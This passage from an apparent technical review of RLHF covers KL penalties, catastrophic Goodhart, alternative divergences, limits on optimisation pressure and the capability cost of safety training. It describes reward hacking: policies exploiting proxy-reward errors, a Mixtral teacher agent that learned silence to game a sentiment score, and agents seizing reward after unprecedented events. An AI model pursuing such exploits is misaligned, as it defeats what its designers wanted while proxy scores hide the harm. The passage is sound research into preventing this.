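A finite limit on the penalty therefore rules out only behaviour that the reference policy never produces, because only that behaviour has an infinite penalty. Language models normally have no such behaviour. They convert their internal scores into probabilities with a softmax, a function that gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability above zero, so every output has a finite penalty.

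Removing a behaviour requires a much smaller departure from the reference policy than adding one. Korbak and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never curse. Its target distribution gives zero probability to every text with a curse word and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. If the reference policy curses in 1% of outputs, the target's KL divergence from it is only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Excluding a rare behaviour can thus leave nearly everything else intact, provided that someone can recognise the behaviour.

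### When errors in the reward have a heavy tail

The reward model's score U for an answer is the answer's true value V plus an error X. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty protects V when X is occasionally very large. The result depends on how quickly extreme values of X become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential function of that level. Financial returns are an example.

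Their first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite average. However high the target and however small the limit on KL divergence, some other distribution stays within the limit and has an average score above the target. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of scores above it from p to c/t, for a chosen number c. Since these scores all exceed t, the average rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence from the original distribution is about c/t times log(1/p). With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

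Suppose the reference policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t². One output in a million then scores above 1,000, and these outputs average 2,000. Raising their share to 1% adds about 20 points to the average score and requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference policy. Raising the share of outputs that score above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 20 points with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t), a light tail, adding 20 points in this way would require about 20 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and slightly more at higher thresholds.

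A further theorem shows that when scores are light-tailed, a KL budget does limit the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the budget does. Another extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, assuming that each step adds the chosen token to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. If V is light-tailed but the errors make U heavy-tailed, then some policies score arbitrarily high and stay arbitrarily close to the reference policy, yet are no more useful than it. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

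The theorems prove that such policies exist but do not show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β is more likely to end far from the reference policy, possibly with high true value. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. Once the average score is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can stay within the budget by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall.

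They also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the optimal policy's true value without limit. Without independence, this can fail. In their counterexample, V follows a standard normal distribution, while the error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. A very high score then almost always comes from an answer in that middle range with a large error. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average of V as 0. It is 1, because the answers with very high scores are concentrated near the top of the middle range, but their conclusion that further selection stops helping still holds.

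To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, built on language models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used the larger model, Starling, to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts looked roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed, but its scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings that Starling scores too highly found one with a score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to produce this string that using it for 1% of outputs would create a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

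Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems hard to produce with these particular reward models. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Light tails also do not explain why earlier experiments found that true quality eventually falls as optimisation continues. Kwa and colleagues attribute this fall to dependence between error and value, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of RLHF.

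### Limiting or discounting the reward

Catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur if the reward is light-tailed or bounded. When rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy makes no output more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the trusted model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million output could still rise to about 2%. Bounding the reward keeps the score from inflating without limit, but the highest-scoring outputs can still be bad.

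Limits can also reduce capability. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose developers clip its rewards to a fixed range. The agent then has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one, or a good trade from an exceptional one.

Another approach is to discount scores that the reward model is unsure of. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards. Their pessimistic version of the KL-regularised objective gives each answer the effective reward

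−β ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over that distribution. If an answer is equally likely to deserve 0 or 10 and β = 1, its effective reward is about 0.69 instead of the mean of 5. A large β brings the figure close to the mean, and a small one brings it close to the worst case. Such pessimism only helps when the estimated distribution includes the error. A reward model that is confidently wrong still passes on an inflated score.

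### When the trusted model is only an imitation

Cohen and colleagues identify a weakness in using a language model as the reference policy. Developers may trust the people whose behaviour the model learned from, but the KL penalty measures distance from the model, which only imitates those people.

A policy can be close to the imitation but far from the people it imitates, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action and the imitation takes it 0.1% of the time. The KL divergence from the person to the imitation is only 0.001 nats. If a new policy copies the imitation exactly, its KL divergence to the imitation is zero, but its KL divergence to the person is infinite because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

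Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that nobody could build. It considers every computable rule that might have produced the human actions, gives more prior weight to rules with shorter programs, and updates by Bayes' theorem. This method is known as Solomonoff induction. The theorem concerns the moment when something unprecedented happens, such as a situation that appears nowhere in the human data. From then on, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward at a small KL divergence from the imitator. The proof runs as follows:

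1. Every rule has a twin that behaves identically until the unprecedented event and then switches to pursuing reward.
2. The twin's program needs some number Δ of extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. The event has not happened before, so both rules predicted the human data equally well. Their relative weights have not changed.
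4. When the event occurs, the imitator must still assign a share of about 2^(−Δ) to the reward-seeking behaviour.
5. The agent waits for the event and then makes that behaviour certain, at a cost of roughly Δ bits.

If Δ were 20, which is unrealistically short for a real program, the share would be about one in a million and the divergence 13.9 nats. The agent incurs this divergence once, and the bound does not grow with the length of its remaining life. More human data help very little, because although they make simple unprecedented events scarcer, the complexity of the simplest one that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

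Like the theorem on heavy tails, this one shows only that such a policy exists. The policy is a safety problem if near-maximal reward means bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues assume it does, based on other work about competent agents with a wrong objective.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, using the base version of the model as the reference policy. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation of up to 256 tokens. Its reward depended on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never started to learn. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

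Allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also fell silent, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which the base model also assigned high probability to further silence. Agents allowed 10 nats moved towards the same behaviour, with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

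A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a behaviour that the base model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from the human data than from the model. With a budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats they were more frequent, even though the budget per token was lower. The total budget is therefore more informative than the average per token.

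The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out. It does not confirm the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and earning the most reward is not what makes silence simple. There were also only seven runs, three with 20 nats and four with 10, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

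The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible rules for how the trusted person behaves and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. A wide enough set contains the true rule with any chosen level of confidence. When it does, the imitator never overestimates an action's true probability, so any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the trusted person. An action the person would never take gets zero probability and stays excluded.

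The guarantee reduces capability in two ways. Where the plausible rules disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability, though these requests become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues also expect any method that rules out radically inhuman behaviour to limit superhuman performance. They could not test the ideal version because it is impossible to compute. They suggest approximating it with several models, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

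### Penalties that charge more for rare outputs

The KL divergence penalises occasional use of a very rare output only slightly, and other measures of distance penalise it by different amounts. In the calculations below, a behaviour becomes more common than its stated frequency under the reference policy, while all other outputs keep their relative proportions. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the rows use different units.

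| Measure of distance | One in a million, raised to 1% | One in a trillion, raised to 1% | One in a million, made certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.08 | 0.22 | 13.8 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 4.6 | 18.4 | 13.8 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 50 | 50 million | 500,000 |

Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two models assign to any set of outputs. It barely depends on how rare a behaviour was under the trusted model. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person. Total variation is a worse measure than KL when reward-maximising behaviour is the danger.

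The chi-squared divergence depends on the average of π(x)/π₀(x) instead of the average of its logarithm. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines it with KL. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy then makes an output at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as π₀ does. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 11, up to a constant, compared with 22,000 for KL alone.

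With high probability, the trained model's true reward comes close to that of any rival policy that the training data cover well. The bound on the gap is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of human comparisons and C is the average of π(x)/π₀(x) over the rival's outputs. If the rival always shows a behaviour that π₀ shows one time in a million, C is a million, and getting the same bound takes about a million times as many comparisons as for a rival with C = 1. The method is safe from overoptimisation because its guarantee is weak for behaviour that the data rarely show. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, human preferences that follow a standard statistical model, and a hypothesis class that contains the optimal regularised policy.

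Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy that correlates with true reward on the reference policy's own behaviour. They apply the chi-squared divergence to the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, and prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. In standard deviations under the reference policy, and with χ² as the average of π/π₀ minus 1, the bound has the form

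true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ,

where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, true reward rises by at least 0.5. The bound does not require independent errors, but developers rarely know ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic control and blood-glucose regulation, and on RLHF. It often achieved higher true reward than KL regularisation and was less sensitive to the choice of penalty weight.

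*Rényi divergence* is a family that includes KL as the limiting case of order 1. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(π‖π₀) = ln E_π[(π(x)/π₀(x))^(α−1)] / (α − 1).

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a Rényi budget as an answer to catastrophic Goodhart. Under this budget, the optimal policy multiplies an answer's reference probability by a power of the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold, and never gives answers below the threshold. This power grows far more slowly with reward than the exponential in the KL solution. But if the budget is large enough, the policy still gives only the highest-reward answers. If those answers make up one in a million of the reference policy's outputs, a budget of 13.8 nats is enough at any Rényi order.

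Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the average proxy reward if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This condition covers some heavy-tailed rewards but excludes power laws, such as the 1/t² example above. The theorem does not bound true value, and its limit on the gain in proxy reward stays above zero even when the budget is zero.

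Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on small language models, using a stronger reward model as a proxy for true value. In the first, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on scores made heavy-tailed by raising their magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it typically rose and levelled off. In the second, the policy tried to exploit a reward model using strings of tokens that didn't have to make sense. The score from a separate reward model was again falling at the end of the KL run, but it levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

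All the runs used β = 1. Rényi divergence of an order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so the Rényi penalty was at least as strong as the KL penalty at any given policy. A larger KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the penalty.

Replacing KL does not necessarily help. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that two common alternatives, forward KL (which swaps the two models in the formula) and Jensen–Shannon divergence, are vulnerable to excessive rewards, though its demonstration uses a network with only 24 parameters. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested a penalty that accounts for how similar tokens are in meaning. Answers from a 2-billion-parameter model trained with this penalty won 71% of comparisons against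 standard KL training on summaries but only 53% on dialogue.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients rather than distance from a reference policy. Large gradients indicate that small changes to the model would change its results sharply. When the strength of each method was tuned, this did better than a KL penalty, especially with weak reward models. With the strongest reward model, periodically replacing the reference policy with the current model worked slightly better. These results are measurements of trained models and don't guarantee true value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes finding the conditions under which optimising a proxy remains safe as one of the field's most important open problems.

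## When limiting a model improves the result

A KL penalty normally lowers the proxy reward a model can reach, but this is a loss only if the missing reward reflected something the designers wanted. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates this with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold. A genie grants the wish in full, and the king's food, water and daughter turn to gold. A weaker genie that could change only one object a day would have granted much less of the wish and left the king far better off.

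*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses separate symbols for proxy reward and value. G_S(π) is a policy's expected score on the criterion its designers specified, and G_H(π) is its expected score on the human objective behind that criterion. A safety measure that replaces policy π with π′ lowers proxy reward by G_S(π) − G_S(π′) and value by G_H(π) − G_H(π′). These differences can have opposite signs, as they did for the self-driving car, whose collision limit lowered its proxy reward but made it more valuable to its designers.

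### Why competence is the danger

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that we should expect opposite signs once an agent is capable enough. In their model, a designer specifies a proxy reward once. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, and the environment turns that policy into an outcome. The true reward lies between −1 and 1, and both it and the proxy depend only on the outcome. They call such rewards *consequentialist*, in contrast to *deontological* ones, which judge the actions themselves, as when a model learns to imitate people.

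An agent that knows nothing about the environment or the reward does little harm in the settings they consider. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and stays down, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained reward network would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. If it acts at random, the engineers will almost never accept its changes, so the grid carries on as before. A very competent agent, rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests, could look for any state of the world that scores well on both measures, including, to add an invented example, one in which the grid has no outages because it has no customers left.

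Their theorem concerns how much the designer must tell the agent to avoid this. Let V† be the level of true value below which the result counts as a catastrophe. Let v be the average true value that results from maximising an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent can bring about any particular outcome. If the agent achieves at least V†, the proxy must contain at least

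(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here KL compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. This factor grows with the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome. The factor 1/p appears because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs a long list of acceptable alternatives.

With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p equal to one in a billion, the KL factor is 2.3 bits and the designer must convey 2.3 billion bits. A human choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so this would take over two billion comparisons. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The formula gives a KL factor of that size only if v is extremely close to zero,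 because halving v adds only about half a bit.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about another. An extended version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this helps much, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, which leaves p as small as before. But every policy leads to an outcome in some group, so 1/p cannot exceed the number of groups. If human preferences distinguished only a million kinds of outcome, the agent would need a manageable amount of information. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how many unrelated distinctions people care about, which nobody has measured.

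It also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable. This assumption still allows doing nothing to be a good policy, because it leaves open which policy leads to which outcome. It is less plausible when people have shaped their world or been shaped by it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, notes that people want oxygen and evolved on a planet that has it.

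### The right amount of pressure

Under these assumptions, an agent with unlimited competence fails if the designer can convey only a modest amount of information, but a limited agent can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues limit the agent with a KL penalty. Their reference policy is a random choice among the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the reward. The agent maximises λ times the proxy reward, minus the KL divergence, so λ measures optimisation pressure and corresponds to 1/β in the usual objective.

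They prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive λ give a higher expected true value than the best uninformed policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The law holds only if policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in true value. The proof builds a proxy from a faint copy of the true reward plus independent noise. As λ rises from zero, true value initially increases at a rate proportional to its variance among the default policies. The noise makes no difference on average at first, because the agent has barely begun to select for it.

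In an invented example, an agent chooses among billions of policies that look alike in advance. About 90% of them leave things as they are, 10% make a real improvement, and one in a billion exploits an error in the proxy reward. Leaving things as they are has a true value of 5 and an improvement has a true value of 6, and the proxy reward matches both. An exploit has a true value of 0 but a proxy reward of 10.

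| λ | Chance of an exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in a billion | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.70 | 5.68 |
| 4 | 7% | 6.15 | 5.44 |
| 5 | 82% | 9.27 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 99.6% | 9.98 | 0.02 |

A limit near λ = 3 avoids the collapse and improves on the starting point, as Marklund and colleagues claim the right limit does. Their theorem is weaker than this example because it shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not how large the gain is or how to find λ. If a proxy is misleading from the start, even slight optimisation pressure makes the result worse.

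*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning with a different argument. Its model has a finite set of world states, each with a human value between 0 and 1, and an agent whose values match the human ones in all but a small share of states. If people regard no state as perfect, a mismatch in a single state can allow a disaster, because the agent may give the worst state the top score. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. The result proves that such an agent could pass the designers' check, but it does not show that training is likely to produce one.

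Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top share of options instead of taking the best. In the example with billions of policies, a quantilizer that used the top 5% would nearly always choose a real improvement, and its average true value would be almost exactly 6, better than any setting of λ. It would do poorly at the railway junction, where choosing at random among the agent's top three settings causes a crash one time in three and has an average human value of 0.53, against 0.50 for choosing among all four. A quantilizer works well when harmful high-scoring options are rare, but at the junction they make up a quarter of the options.

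Random behaviour is also dangerous at the junction, as it is in a car on a motorway. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that random actions can be very damaging in some environments. Their argument for limiting competence applies where causing serious harm requires skill.

### How bad is catastrophic?

Researchers usually measure an agent's shortfall from the best possible performance. That doesn't distinguish an agent that helps less than it might have from one that does damage. Measuring from the worst possible performance has a different problem, since it describes an agent that is trying to do harm, whereas the usual worry is an agent that does harm as a by-product. Marklund and colleagues therefore define catastrophe using two other reference values:

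- The *baseline value*, V∅, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before.
- The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, it is a random sequence of states that is independent of the true reward and has the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

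Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

When the baseline is the higher of the two, η says how much of the difference the agent has destroyed. At η = 0 the agent has done no good, and at η = 1 it has undone everything that made the baseline better than an arbitrary course of events. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but only at a tiny η. (Cross and colleagues use the same term for value below a fixed level η, which is a different idea.)

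Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48 × 48 grid. One randomly placed square is the most desirable and another is the least, and rewards fade with distance from each. People have already brought the state of the world fairly close to the good square and keep moving it closer. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from expected progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because a square chosen without regard to the designer's wishes is as likely to be near the bad square as the good one.

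For η = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7.8 = 3.9. An agent with an expected value of 2 is below the threshold and has destroyed (7.8 − 2)/7.8, or about 74%, of the difference between 0 and 7.8. An agent with an expected value above 7.8 has improved matters, even if it is far from perfect.

Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft, in which players build structures out of blocks, as an example with more at stake than a position on a grid. A human player spends a long time building a city, and the designer then considers adding an AI agent to help. The world has a billion cells, each of which can hold one of 440 kinds of block. Filling every cell at random is a very simple distribution. Their Python program for it has 12 symbols besides the standard opening and closing code, and the resulting world almost certainly contains no buildings or parks. Another short program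 fills the whole world with air. They argue informally that no program of 12 symbols could describe a city that the designer would like, so the orthogonal value amounts to losing the city. Such a program also could not describe a city that the designer would detest, such as one built in the shape of giant spiders, so the orthogonal value is still far above the worst case.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological. Their theorem on proxies used a different lower reference point, the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. They later dropped this definition because it relies on non-obvious facts about what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. The two reference points are the same under the theorem's assumption of independent rewards.

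Like a limit on average harm, this definition can hide rare disasters. In the grid example, a 10% chance of losing everything has an expected value of 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.02, the same as losing a tenth for certain. Both are 0.1-catastrophic, although people could recover far more easily from losing a tenth.

### Finding the limit and keeping to it

The case for limiting capability assumes that the agent's objective never changes. Marklund and colleagues agree that fixing the objective in advance is not the best approach, and propose that the agent keep learning what people want. The designer could watch the agent act and correct it, the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, and it could learn about preferences from the environment. They leave open when this approach would prevent a catastrophe, and it would also require a corrigible agent.

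Many current systems only loosely fit the theoretical model of an agent that maximises a reward. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen, so it does not explicitly maximise a reward while in use. Some researchers worry that such a system could still behave as if it did, according to Marklund and colleagues, who call for work on when frozen systems are safe.

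Even if a good limit exists, a developer has to find it without causing the catastrophe. In the table above, proxy reward keeps rising as true value collapses, so the developer can't use it to detect the collapse. Checking a sample of the model's choices would help at λ = 3, where about one in 900 is an exploit, if the checkers can recognise an exploit and a single one does no lasting damage. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to stop training early that provably avoids over-optimisation. Any such guarantee needs an assumption about how the proxy relates to the true reward, because otherwise the true reward could begin to fall at the first step.

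Competition adds pressure to choose a looser limit. Suppose one developer stops at λ = 3 and a rival continues to λ = 4. The rival's model scores higher on proxy reward, 6.15 against 5.70, but its true value is 0.24 lower. Customers who judge by demonstrations or test scores that share the proxy's errors will choose the rival. They may return to the first developer if they are harmed themselves and can trace the harm to the rival's model, but not if the harm falls on other people or appears years later. Marklund and colleagues do not address this problem, since their model contains only one designer.

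### What remains of the capability cost

Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting capability also limits the value an AI system can produce, and they call reducing risk without that sacrifice an important open problem. The table separates the two effects. An agent under unlimited pressure earns a proxy reward of 10, so a developer who stops at λ = 3 gives up 4.3 points of proxy reward. Four of those points are the difference between an exploit and a real improvement, and losing them does the designers no harm. The other 0.3 is a real loss, because the limited agent still leaves things as they were about 31% of the time, although a better policy was available.

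To make this division, a developer needs to measure the work people want done separately from the proxy reward, for example with programming problems whose solutions an expert can check. If a model solves fewer of these problems after safety training than it solved honestly before, the whole drop is lost capability.

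## What safety training has cost language models

After safety training, language models have scored anywhere from higher than before to about 31 percentage points lower, depending on the starting model, the training data and the tests used.

### Early losses and gains

GPT-3 lost some capability when OpenAI taught it to follow instructions. The original model had 175 billion parameters and only continued the text it was given. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI first trained it on answers written by people and then applied RLHF. Human judges preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, but RLHF alone lowered scores on several standard tests. The researchers recovered part of the loss by mixing text from GPT-3's original training data into the RLHF stage,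 using eight such examples for every answer the model practised on.

| Test, with no worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about facts in a passage) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

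The mixture recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation but only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. When the prompt included worked examples, the remaining deficit on DROP shrank from 12.3 points to 1.9. Part of the apparent loss may therefore have come from the model's phrasing, because DROP gives credit for matching the words of a reference answer.

A stronger KL penalty was less effective at restoring the lost scores. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty weight to 100 times its usual value on a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the scores did not fully recover and reward dropped sharply. The penalty applies to the model's answers to customers' prompts, which may be why it did little to protect performance on other kinds of text.

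Safety training explains only part of these losses, because the people who ranked answers for training put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked it to be respectful.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already found both gains and losses from a milder measure, which was to put 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each task. With this prompt, code-writing models of 13 and 52 billion parameters solved more programming problems, while smaller ones solved fewer. The prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, but changes in formatting made a much larger difference. Askell and colleagues cautioned that stronger interventions might still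 reduce capability.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested how training for helpfulness and harmlessness affected capability. In some conversations, paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and marked the more harmful answer. After RLHF on both sets of judgements, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters had a higher average score across seven tests than the same models without RLHF when the prompts contained no worked examples, and about the same average when they did. Small models scored much lower after RLHF. Bai and colleagues warned that studies of small models alone could mislead people about large ones.

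Size cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 was more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model and still lost points. The two companies also used different tests. Most of Anthropic's seven tests are multiple choice, and the only one on which its large models did not improve, TriviaQA, requires a written answer. OpenAI's biggest losses were also on tests with written answers. Both results are consistent with RLHF changing a model's writing more than its knowledge, though there are too few tests to be sure.

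Both companies started from a raw model that had never learned to answer questions as an assistant. Training can raise such a model's scores just by teaching it what kind of answer to give. A model that already has this skill has less to gain from further training and can still lose other abilities.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the cost for models that already reasoned well. They took three openly available reasoning models, s1.1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (DeepSeek below) and LIMO, each with 32 billion parameters. Other developers had built all three from the same chatbot, Qwen-32B-instruct. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times. They did this separately with two datasets:

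- DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with the same one-sentence thought, that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal.
- SafeChain gives a long chain of reasoning, different for each question, before the refusal.

The safety test consisted of 1,000 harmful questions that the models had not seen in training, and a separate moderation model judged each model's answers. The reasoning tests were AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (doctoral-level science questions) and MATH500 (a broader set of mathematics problems). The results for s1.1, in percentages, were as follows.

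| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.91 points, which left s1.1 worse at these tests than Qwen had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain roughly halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.09 points.

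The measured loss of accuracy depends on the baseline. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same model before safety training as its baseline and reports a loss of 7.09 points for SafeChain. Compared with Qwen, the model before reasoning training, the SafeChain version of s1.1 is 15.55 points more accurate and gives nearly twice as many harmful answers. Reasoning training had increased both accuracy and harmful answers, and SafeChain reversed only part of each increase.

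Some of these differences amount to very few problems. AIME24 has only 30, so the 10-point loss from SafeChain is three problems. On MATH500, the loss from SafeChain was 21 problems out of 500. The losses from DirectRefusal are much harder to attribute to chance, since s1.1 solved 214 fewer MATH500 problems after that training.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the other two models, using GPQA as the only reasoning test.

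| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 | 60.40 | 0.80 | 30.80 |
| DeepSeek | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.70 | 6.30 | 42.10 |
| LIMO | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.50 | 1.20 | 30.50 |

After training on SafeChain, LIMO was 8.08 points less accurate, with no measured gain in safety. DeepSeek lost only 1.01 points, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek lost little accuracy because a related DeepSeek model had generated SafeChain's reasoning, which made the training text more familiar.

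If a safety target allows harmful answers to at most 10% of the test questions, SafeChain misses it on all three models. DirectRefusal meets it on all three but lowers GPQA accuracy by 14.64 to 23.24 points.

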